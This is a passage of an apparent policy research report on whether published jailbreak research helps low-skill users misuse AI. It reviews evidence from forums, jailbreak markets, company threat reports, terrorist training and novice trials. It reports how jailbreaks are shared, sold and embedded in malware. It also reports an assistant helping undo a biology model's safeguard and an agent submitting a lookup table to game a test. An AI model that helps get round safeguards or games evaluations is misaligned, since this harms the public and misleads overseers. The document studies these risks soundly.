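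If the same tendency affects attack papers, a summary will make an attack sound more powerful than it is. A paper may report that a technique got past two versions of one model in a little over half of the tests, while the summary says that the technique breaks AI safeguards. Someone who reads only the summary might waste time trying the attack on a model where it never worked, or on one that the company has since fixed. The exaggeration could also attract people who would have found an accurate summary dull, and some of them may open the paper. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

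How much practical detail survives depends mainly on length and format. The platform that Du and colleagues built on top of Daily Papers shows what a machine-written page holds. Google's Gemini reads the abstract and, where available, the full paper, and produces:

- a summary of two to four sentences, averaging 551 characters (roughly 85 words)
- a list of strengths and weaknesses, averaging 1,827 characters
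- two or three topic labels
- four to six technical keywords

Such a page has room to name a technique and explain its basic idea, particularly when the model has read the whole paper, but it has no field for prompts, settings or code. If an attack is simple enough to describe completely in one sentence, the summary would still include it, and a low-skill user could copy it from there. The keywords may also matter, since a newcomer could use them as search terms. These points are inferred from the format alone. None of the accuracy tests scored summaries of attack papers for usable detail, although such a test would be easy to run. A researcher could give one group of readers the summary and another the paper, and ask both to list what they would need to carry out the attack.

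### The accuracy and audience of AI-made podcasts

In the podcast tests by Dutta and colleagues, scripts based on academic papers were less faithful to their sources than scripts based on the other four kinds of document. They averaged 3.38 out of 5 across the models, against 4.05 for scripts based on government policy reports. An AI judge gave these scores, so ten people also rated 328 turns of conversation to check them. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.63, which is decent agreement, but the judge could still be wrong in individual cases.

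The unfaithful parts could still be true. One NotebookLM episode about a famous 2017 paper mentioned ChatGPT, which appeared five years later. The remark was true but came from the model's general knowledge. How well the scripts covered a document's main points depended heavily on the model, with GPT-4o averaging 4.81 out of 5 and LLaMA 3.3 averaging 2.75. Someone listening to a strong model's episode on an attack paper would therefore probably hear the main claims mixed with background from elsewhere, and would have no way to tell them apart.

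The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reports a study led by Philip Moons of the University of Leuven, in which ten researchers judged NotebookLM podcasts about their own nursing papers without knowing at first that a machine had made them. They thought the episodes captured the key points in very simple terms, but noticed inaccuracies, missing context and hype, with the hosts calling ordinary findings "groundbreaking". Half were surprised to learn that the hosts were artificial. All thought the format would best suit patients and the general public. The sample was small, and Moons edits the journal that published both the papers and the study.

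Podcasts come up in discussions of jailbreaks because they suit a general audience, but there is little evidence about who listens. In Podnews' *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026), a trade association describes a survey of 5,473 US adults, of whom 22% found AI-generated hosts acceptable and 51% did not. Among monthly podcast listeners, 29% found them acceptable. The survey concerned podcasts in general, and finding AI-generated hosts acceptable doesn't mean regularly listening to them discuss research.

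Classroom studies are more relevant. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports that Rezvani (2026) compared two semesters of a US university course on information systems and found higher exam scores in the semester when students had NotebookLM podcasts and study guides. The classes may have differed in other ways, and the study guides may account for most of the difference. In another study, 60% of pharmacy students listened to an AI-made episode to the end, according to *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*. Their teacher had chosen the material, and they had a reason to finish it. Rettberg notes that researchers treat NotebookLM as a tool for explaining things to non-experts, and that none of them examine its podcasts as media. None of this work gives audience figures for podcasts about AI papers, including papers about attacks.

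### Released code

AI researchers use GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to help them follow their field. Guandalino and colleagues linked 444,000 GitHub projects to 558,000 AI papers. About 77% of AI papers were mentioned in at least one project within a year of publication, as were almost all of the most-cited 1%. A mention is a looser connection than a code release because it includes any reference to the paper on a project's introductory page, even if the project is a reading list or someone else's program that borrows an idea.

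Programmers react quickly to new papers. Guandalino and colleagues trained a model to predict which 1,000 of 94,525 recent papers would have the most citations after a year. Adding GitHub data, such as how many users had starred or copied a project, improved precision by up to 12 percentage points over a model that already used author information and early citations. The GitHub data helped most one to two weeks after publication, which suggests that enough people had found the projects by then to indicate which papers would be highly cited. For an attack paper, that is within the 20 days that the worked example allows for a fix.

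Papers with code also attract more attention. In *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) examined the papers accepted by five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. Those with public code had on average more than twice as many citations as those without. They did not match the papers for quality or topic, and they point out that the link may not be causal. Strong groups may be more likely to release their code. This comparison is therefore weaker than the one for the two accounts on X, which paired similar papers.

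Other programmers build on only a small part of what researchers release. When projects credit earlier ones, 81.5% of the credits go to the most popular fifth. If attack code follows the same pattern, a few toolkits account for most of the reuse, and their maintainers' decisions matter more than the average author's. The share of papers with public code fell at all five conferences in 2025, after several years of growth. Hicsonmez and colleagues attribute missing code to lack of time, departing staff and companies' legal, security or commercial concerns. They do not say how much of the decline, if any, is due to worries about misuse.

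An expert can often reproduce a paper's method without its code. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an experiment by Raff, who tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the official programs. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Clear writing predicted success better than anything else. An AI system that writes programs from papers has scored about 45% on a public benchmark. If attack papers resemble the rest of the field, withholding code therefore slows a skilled attacker and perhaps keeps them from reproducing a third of the attacks.

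Released code may cover only some of the experiments, differ from what the paper describes, fail to install or need expensive hardware. These problems hinder low-skill users more than experts, who can repair a broken program. A polished, well-documented attack tool therefore helps low-skill users more than the untidy scripts behind a paper, though both count as papers with code in the statistics.

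GitHub's public figures also exclude the users who matter most here, those who download an attack and run it without telling anyone. Guandalino and colleagues chose the site partly because its activity comes from a specialised audience with a practical interest in the work. They recorded stars, copies, reported problems and proposed changes, all of which require an account and some involvement.

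## Observations of jailbreaks in online communities, chat logs and criminal use

Private use of an attack doesn't show up in GitHub stars, but some people who run attacks privately leave traces elsewhere. They swap prompts on forums, their chats end up in public datasets, AI companies catch them and close their accounts, and a few later describe what they did in interviews. These traces are more direct evidence of misuse than citations or downloads are, but researchers can learn much more from them about what people did with AI models than about where the jailbreaks came from.

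### Prompts that people shared in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, the first systematic study of jailbreak sharing, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. About 9% of the prompts (1,405) were jailbreaks, which they identified mainly from the labels users had put on their own posts. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

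Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 (79%) did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine jailbreaks each on average. If no two of these accounts shared the same jailbreak, about 3% of the accounts supplied 18% of the jailbreaks. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on Discord over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks into 131 clusters by similarity of wording. More than 90% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. A typical small cluster lasted 42 days, and two accounts shared it on two sources. The larger clusters lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts and seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest, which is plausible because the comments under a post were often about whether the prompt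 worked. If so, a low-skill user who arrives late has an advantage, since other people have already discarded most of the prompts that fail.

A jailbreak usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. The worked model of exposure uses this figure as its longest diffusion lag, but nobody has measured how long a jailbreak takes to get from a paper to a forum. The lag also varied widely. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites, apparently because its users asked each other not to post it in public, where companies might notice. This was in effect an embargo, and it kept the jailbreak from both low-skill users elsewhere and the people who could have blocked it.

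Until September 2023, Reddit and Discord had supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks, but from that month on, websites supplied more than 75%. Two of the largest clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, a site where anyone can post a prompt. Shen and colleagues noticed that users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer both as a service. Such a jailbreak has no lag between forum and website, and visitors don't have to paste anything. Aggregation therefore gave low-skill users quicker access to jailbreaks in 2023, but the aggregators collected prompts rather than papers.

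Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest clusters, on 390 questions about subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. GPT-3.5, then the standard ChatGPT model, answered 69% of the questions with the average jailbreak and nearly all of them with the best one. It also answered 41% with no jailbreak, partly because the questions covered subjects such as financial advice and political lobbying, which it often discussed anyway. The average jailbreak therefore raised the share of questions answered by only about 28 percentage points.

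Five of the jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. That is twelve times as long as the time to fix assumed in the worked model. Publicity alone apparently did not prompt the company to act quickly, at least in 2023. An update to ChatGPT in November of that year cut the success rate to below 10% for 71% of the jailbreaks, but the most effective ones still succeeded 48% of the time, and slightly reworded versions of them did so up to 86% of the time.

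Shen and colleagues also published the prompts they had collected, after reporting their findings to OpenAI, FlowGPT and three other organisations. The prompts had gone from hobbyists to academics and then back to the public in a tidier form. Anyone can download such collections, and developers can use them to train detectors.

### Ordinary chat logs

Forum posts show what people chose to share, which may differ from what they type into a chatbot. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined about 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Two collections of general chatbot use, LMSYS and WildChat, supplied almost 90% of the conversations. The other datasets included chats that people had posted on the site ShareGPT and transcripts from two DEF CON hacker conferences.

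Creo and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary chats. They took a balanced sample of about 104,000 conversations and measured 12 features of the text, including length, vocabulary variety, readability and compressibility. They compared groups using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random message from the first group scores higher than a random message from the second, minus the probability that it scores lower. It is 0 when the groups do not differ and 1 when every message in the first group scores higher than every message in the second.

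The average difference across 36 comparisons was 0.016, which is close to zero, and only three exceeded 0.15. The largest, 0.20, was in length: a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal chat about 60% of the time. Over time, users' messages stayed about as toxic and as complex as before. The model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates.

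They conclude from these results that ordinary users are stuck at a modest level of complexity while defences keep improving. They call this "a fragile equilibrium" and warn that academics could upset it by publishing more sophisticated jailbreaks, which laypeople would copy. The data do not support this warning, though it may be right.

The first problem is the definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's side of it as toxic, and as a success if the model's side was toxic too. They chose this rule because intent is hard to measure, and it makes sense for a study of offensive output. But this software mainly detects insults, threats and obscenity. The rule therefore counts someone who swears at a chatbot as a jailbreaker, and may miss someone who pastes in a jailbreak and politely asks for help with a weapon. If the jailbreak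 group consists largely of rude but otherwise ordinary chats, we would expect it to differ negligibly from the rest. When Shen and colleagues used people's own labels instead, jailbreaks were 1.5 times as long as other prompts.

Complex text is also a poor sign of skill, because an expert might need weeks to find a one-sentence jailbreak and a novice can paste in three pages of somebody else's work. So even with perfect labels, similar levels of complexity would not show that users had reached the limit of their abilities.

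The warning about academics is the weakest part, because Creo and colleagues never measured the effect of a publication. Their time trend uses only WildChat, the one dataset with dates over a long enough period. Academics were publishing attacks, some with code, while those conversations took place, and the users' messages did not visibly change. At face value, this counts slightly against the warning, but it is weak evidence either way because a toxicity score could easily miss a copied attack.

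A better test would use attacks with distinctive wording. A researcher could search dated chat logs for that wording before and after the paper came out, after its code was released and after it appeared on a popular feed. An increase at one of these points would suggest which channel spread the attack. No known study has done this. The test would also need logs from offenders, who are unlikely to post their chats on a sharing site or volunteer at a conference.

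### Markets and middlemen

Trade in jailbreaks has since spread to more platforms. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers a study by Open Measures, which tracks threats across social platforms. Its author, Ryan Aliapoulios, says people come across jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. He says they also advertise on X, in posts that often link to Discord, though he calls this point "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

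IT Brew gives no counts of posts, sellers or buyers, so the size of this market is unclear. It is also unclear how much of the division of labour is new, because Shen and colleagues had already found a group refining jailbreaks on Discord in 2023 but did not look at 4chan or Telegram. Investigators have trouble telling criminals from hobbyists, because breaking an AI company's rules can be legal.

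Criminals follow new models closely. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, describes offers on Telegram of jailbreaks for recent Claude models. A Russian-speaking user posted about Fable 5 on a dark-web forum on June 10, 2026, a day after Anthropic released it. ZeroFox calls the jailbreaks "alleged". Sellers can advertise jailbreaks that do not work, and cheated customers are unlikely to go to the police. ZeroFox also warns that it cannot always verify information from its sources, which include covert contact with criminals.

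Some sellers hide the jailbreak from their customers. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an underground service called Xanthorox, whose operators claimed to have their own model but were in fact using jailbroken commercial models. Customers of such a service only buy answers, so they need even less skill than someone who pastes in a jailbreak. The operator needs one working jailbreak and a supply of accounts, so news of a new attack is valuable to a few operators even if their customers would never read it.

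Supplying accounts is also a business. Google's investigators report in the May 2026 edition that offenders use automated sign-ups and account switching to get anonymous access to premium models. A published jailbreak is of little use to someone whose accounts keep getting banned, so closing accounts can limit misuse even when the jailbreak still works.

### What AI companies see

AI companies can see misuse better than anyone else because they can read what offenders typed. In the largest published analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Guru and colleagues picked the ones with enough detail for analysis, summarised what each user had done, and matched the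 summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods.

Two thirds of the accounts (560) were used to write malware with Claude. Only 54 were used to get Claude's help in moving around inside a network the user had already broken into, but these were among the most dangerous. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for how threatening the user was, how much the model had contributed, and how much damage the user had done or could do. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

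Better detection may account for part of that rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The score also measures how much an account should worry defenders and does not predict whether its attacks would succeed. The sample includes only accounts whose users Anthropic caught, so it may contain too few users with better jailbreaks, who may be harder to catch.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users employed about 16 hacking methods on average and the most skilled about 20, so people with little expertise were attempting nearly as wide a range of work as experts. These findings seem to support the fear about low-skill users, but they concern skill at hacking, not at jailbreaking. A novice may get what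 they want without a jailbreak by asking for innocent-looking pieces of code. Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the 832 users had to get past a refusal.

Google's investigators draw on records of how people use its Gemini models and on break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigates. In the tracker's November 2025 edition, they reported that attackers had begun using malware with AI built into it. Three months later, they reported that hackers working for North Korea, Iran, China and Russia had used Gemini to research targets, write convincing emails and fix code. The investigators had not yet seen any of these groups gain a capability that fundamentally changed the threat.

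The jailbreaks in Google's reports are mostly crude. Several state-linked groups relied on simple pretexts, and one group's attempts to create forbidden tools failed because Gemini refused. Professional hackers with government backing could surely have followed a technical paper, but perhaps they did not need to because a simple pretext was enough. Google may also have noticed the crude attempts and missed the better ones.

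Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes a rare case in which the origin of a jailbreak is visible. A user appeared to learn from Gemini's replies in one exchange which pretext worked, then used it for several weeks to get help with phishing and breaking into systems. A rule about publishing research could not have prevented the user from learning the pretext this way.

Google's investigators saw offenders use published code, though it was not jailbreak code. APT41, a group linked to China, repeatedly gave Gemini the introductory pages of open-source tools and asked it to explain the tools and suggest uses. Other hackers experimented with a public GitHub project that packages more than 85,000 old reports of software flaws for a coding assistant to draw on. Both cases resemble the aggregation that worries critics, but the users were not amateurs and the material was ordinary security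 knowledge.

A jailbreak can also spread inside other software. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program discovered by the security company ESET, contains a ready-made prompt for getting past Gemini's filters. Whoever deploys the program uses the jailbreak without having to write or read it. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind PromptSpy and has found no app containing it in its official store.

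Sometimes investigators have no chat log. In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, which they had probably found with the help of AI. The evidence for AI use was their program's textbook formatting and invented severity score. Google does not think the criminals used Gemini. Without records from the company whose model they did use, Google cannot tell whether they needed a jailbreak.

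OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders combine AI with websites, social media accounts and sometimes a second AI model, so a single company may see only part of an operation. Much of that activity probably requires no jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a group of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, translated texts and wrote social media comments. Millions of people ask for the same things every day, and a model has little reason to refuse.

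Investigators can learn more by matching a company's records with outside sources. OpenAI (2025) linked a set of accounts used to develop malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The same method could trace a jailbreak in a banned account to where the user found it.

### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

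The most detailed account of jailbreaks spreading among people who did not devise them comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 face-to-face interviews there with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two main factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, members of both factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks, repair weapons and improve explosives.

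Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said foreign jihadists had trained them in repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025. One session included about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and explained how to write prompts and jailbreak the models. Some of the teaching took place online, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Former members of the rival faction said they had learned from other jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading through the channels that already spread knowledge of weapons and drones.

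Both factions set up specialist units that managed AI accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the models, so they passed questions up to a commander or specialist, who asked the AI and sent back the answer. When a model refused, the specialists tried to get around the refusal or asked the foreign trainers for help. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions", one former commander told Juelich.

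This arrangement resembles the underground services that sell answers, in that a few trained people handle the jailbreaks for many others who need no skill with AI. It also makes the group less dependent on any particular jailbreak, because someone is available to find a replacement when one stops working. A published prompt that fails after a week might make a lone amateur give up, but it would only slightly inconvenience such a group.

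The former members interviewed may exaggerate or misremember, and they cannot know how well an attack would have gone without AI. One said that a bomb became more powerful after the group took a chatbot's advice, which would be very hard to check. Juelich does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible, and did not test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards. But members of two rival factions independently described similar training and similar units, which makes the broad picture more credible.

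The interview dates also matter, because safeguards changed a great deal in those years. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Former members described training that continued into 2025, which fits the later dates somewhat better. Either way, much of what they described involved models that companies have since replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that their systems are built to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence. Their published replies neither confirm nor dispute the former members' accounts.

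### Where the jailbreaks came from

In this evidence, no investigator traced a criminal's jailbreak to a research paper. Most were not in a position to find such a link, so the lack of a finding is not reassuring.

| Evidence | What the investigators examined | What they could tell about the origin of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Forums, chat servers, prompt websites and datasets | Where a jailbreak first appeared among the 14 sources, but not whether its poster had taken it from a paper |
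| Creo and colleagues | Public chat logs | Nothing, because they labelled conversations by toxicity |
| Open Measures, as reported by IT Brew | 4chan, Discord, Telegram and X | That groups develop jailbreaks on Discord, without any figures |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 accounts banned by Anthropic | Nothing, because they classified what users did to their victims |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Use of Gemini, and break-ins | In one case, that the user had apparently learned from the model's replies |
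| Juelich, as reported by HSToday | Interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram | That foreign trainers taught the jailbreaks, but not where the trainers had learned them |

When the origin of a jailbreak can be identified, it is a hobbyist, a trainer or the user's own trial and error. This slightly favours the view that rules for researchers would miss most of the supply of jailbreaks. However, the cases are few and may not be typical, because investigators can recognise a crude pretext more easily than an advanced attack, and companies have good reason to leave the most effective jailbreaks out of public reports.

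An attempt to trace a jailbreak's origin can also stop too early. A Discord user who posts a jailbreak may have adapted it from a paper, and a foreign trainer may have got it from that user. Anyone who looked no further back would mistake the user or the trainer for the source. The earliest jailbreaks are less likely to have come from papers, because few papers on the subject existed when DAN appeared on Reddit in January 2023. By 2026, researchers had published a great many attacks that hobbyists could adapt.

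Better safeguards could also make offenders more dependent on research. AISI's expert already had to develop a new attack for one of the models tested. As pretexts and recycled prompts stop working on the best-defended models, offenders will have to switch to weaker models, find new attacks themselves or get them from people with more skill, such as academics, paid testers and the more capable sellers. Juelich worries more about offenders switching to weaker models, and told the Washington Examiner that one company's strong safeguards do little for society while other companies neglect theirs.

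AI companies could find out how often offenders use published attacks. They have the text of jailbreaks from banned accounts, and papers, code releases and many forum posts are public and dated. A company could search for matching passages, check which public version came first, and publish only the totals. A match would not prove where a user found the text, since the same jailbreak may appear in several places. But the number of jailbreaks with no earlier public match would give a rough idea of how many offenders write their own or get them privately.

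Tracing jailbreaks by offenders who use several companies' models would require combining those companies' records. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where government officials with security clearance and AI company representatives could share information about threats. Hersman wants to understand how terrorists use AI, and the proposal, as the Washington Examiner describes it, does not include tracing jailbreaks. But the centre could also compare a jailbreak that a former fighter remembers with the logs of the companies whose models the group used, which neither an interviewer nor any one company can do alone.

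## Experiments with novices, expert testers and automated reproduction of papers

Because researchers decide who gets which tools, experiments can help estimate what an offender could have done without AI, which even complete chat logs would not show. The existing experiments each cover a different step between a paper and its misuse: how much novices achieve with a model's answers, whether software can turn a paper into a working attack, and how long experts take to find a new jailbreak.

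### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with goals but no instructions.

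The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of those without. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

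So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

The participants' habits suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices had no way to notice the error.

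The companies' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so Hong and colleagues' 77 novices already had most of what a very good jailbreak would have given them. If the models of mid-2025 gave novices only modest help under those conditions, a published jailbreak for the same models could hardly have given them more, at least for laboratory work. The trial did not test how well safeguards hold up, and its models are now several generations old. By December 2025, AISI reported that leading systems were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. However, the models in the trial had also done well on written tests of biology, and the participants couldn't turn that ability into results.

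### Novices at a computer

Models helped far more with work that novices could do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a mix of difficult questions and programming tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. The published factor of 4.16 compares odds, so the rise in accuracy was a little over threefold. On three of the four task sets that experts had also taken, novices with models beat experts without them. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

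These participants used models with safeguards, and 89.6% of those with access gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards barely reduce dangerous use, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The figure comes from an automated reading of what participants wrote, so it counts everyone who did not mention a problem, whether or not they defeated a safeguard. Several of the task sets were academic tests, with questions that may not have triggered refusals. Some participants, though novices in biology, also had experience of testing models or writing prompts.

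But if most of them really met no resistance, they didn't need a jailbreak, and the spread of attack papers would not have affected how well they did.

One task set, a long virology problem, comes close to testing the value of a paper, because every participant received the published paper behind it. The models gave no benefit on this problem. The average score was 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because nobody had to search for the paper. If they are right, much of a model's usual value to a novice comes from finding the right source, which an aggregator also does. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, the models sometimes refused, and no group attempted the problem without the paper.

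There is much less evidence on hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studies only the researcher, who had worked as a systems engineer but had no hacking experience. Using an AI agent built for security work, the researcher solved four of five puzzles from a hacking competition. The fifth was also the hardest for the competitors, and only a quarter of them solved it. One engineer is too small a sample to say much about novices in general, and contest puzzles are deliberately designed to have solutions.

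*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes one case that is closer to a jailbreak. The developers of Evo-2, a public biology model, had tried to make it safer by leaving some data out of its training. A non-expert undid this safeguard in one weekend with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which never refused. Other researchers had already publicly demonstrated the weakness, so the assistant helped someone use a known bypass that they probably could not have carried out alone. GovAI thinks the added risk is low because better biology models are already public.

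None of these experiments gave a summary, a podcast or released code to some novices and withheld it from others, so they cannot show how much any of these channels adds. Measuring that would require a trial that randomly assigned access to them.

### Rebuilding papers without their code

Withholding an attack's code hinders low-skill users only as long as the paper's text is hard to turn into a program.

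In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attack papers into running code, eight of them from the text alone, in an average of 28 minutes each. In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced six methods using about 33,000 tokens (roughly 25,000 words) per paper. The reproductions had an average success rate of 72.65%, compared with 72.86% in the original papers.

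Agents do much worse on ordinary machine-learning research. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading conference. The best agent succeeded with 41% of the papers whose researchers had released their code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% where the trained models were missing and 15% where there was no code. The three groups contained different papers, so the missing code may not explain the whole gap. The four agents were not the strongest available, and their failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed.

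Agents succeed more often when researchers choose papers they know to be sound. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers from scratch and found the leading agents "quite successful", but people had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* summarises a test in which an agent matched all 158 of its recorded targets over 12 runs, but the runs covered only four papers and numerical accuracy varied between runs.

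The most informative experiment for the debate about disclosure is *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Four agents were asked to rebuild three AI tools used in biology, using either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing each tool. The agents had training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access.

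For the simplest tool, whose developers have never released the code, the agents matched the published score even when they had only the abstract. For ProteinMPNN, a well-known tool of medium complexity, they averaged 84.5% of the original's score with the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. No agent clearly succeeded with the most complex tool, and one submitted a lookup table of known answers instead. The average attempt cost $13 to $31, depending on the tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on withholding code alone to control who gets a tool's capabilities.

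This experiment is the closest thing to a test of machine-written summaries, but an abstract usually contains more than a summary in a paper feed, and the readers were capable agents. Some of the agents may also have remembered the tools from training. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, but in only three of the 24 on the tool with unreleased code. An agent could not remember an attack paper that came out last week, so it would probably depend more on the full text.

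Muthupandiyan and colleagues compared each rebuilt tool with the original on only one score, and a rebuilt tool can do well on that score while lacking other abilities the original has. The agents also had ready-to-use training data, which someone working at home would have to find and prepare. For some tools, the developers keep that data private. Many jailbreaks don't present a comparable obstacle because using them doesn't require training a new model. That may be one reason why agents reproduce attack papers more reliably than the papers in Salunkhe and colleagues' test.

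### How far the results on attack papers reach

If a paper's text is enough to reproduce an attack, readers depend less on released code. Raff's attempts to reproduce papers without their code took an expert's time, but with agents, an author who withholds the code and describes the attack completely may delay a well-equipped reader by less than an hour. An embargo on the code alone would achieve little against such a reader, so what the text reveals and when it is published matter more than whether the code is released. The same speed also helps companies test their own models against new attacks.

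How far this extends to low-skill users is uncertain. Fang and colleagues' agents could consult the original code for 22 of the 30 papers, so the evidence on working from text alone comes from only eight. Reproducing a paper's result also differs from breaking a current model. Fang and colleagues compared the attacks on ten models, and those from OpenAI's main series ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Safeguards have improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also retests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, so a published attack that its testers know about is less likely to work.

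Success rates may overstate how much help an attacker gets. In their comparison across models, Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model, to judge whether an attack had worked. A lenient judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal, even if it is vague or wrong. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 in the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. A novice who could not tell good answers from bad ones might get less help than the success rate suggests.

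Average success rates in Wu and colleagues' study closely matched the originals, but reproduced rates for individual methods ranged from 34 percentage points below the original to 37.5 points above it. A rate far above the original does not necessarily mean the reproduced attack is more effective, since it may reflect an easier target or a different way of scoring.

The people who ran these systems were security researchers, who could select suitable papers and recognise a faulty result. A low-skill user would need to obtain a similar system or get an ordinary coding assistant to do the job. Claude Code raised no objection in GovAI's case, but Claude Fable 5 refused the tasks set by Muthupandiyan and colleagues, who had to leave it out. Safeguards on coding assistants may therefore come to matter as much for the spread of attacks as authors' decisions about releasing code. However, an open-weight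 assistant with its refusals removed would lack these safeguards, and two of the four agents that Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested were open-weight models.

### How long experts take to break a model

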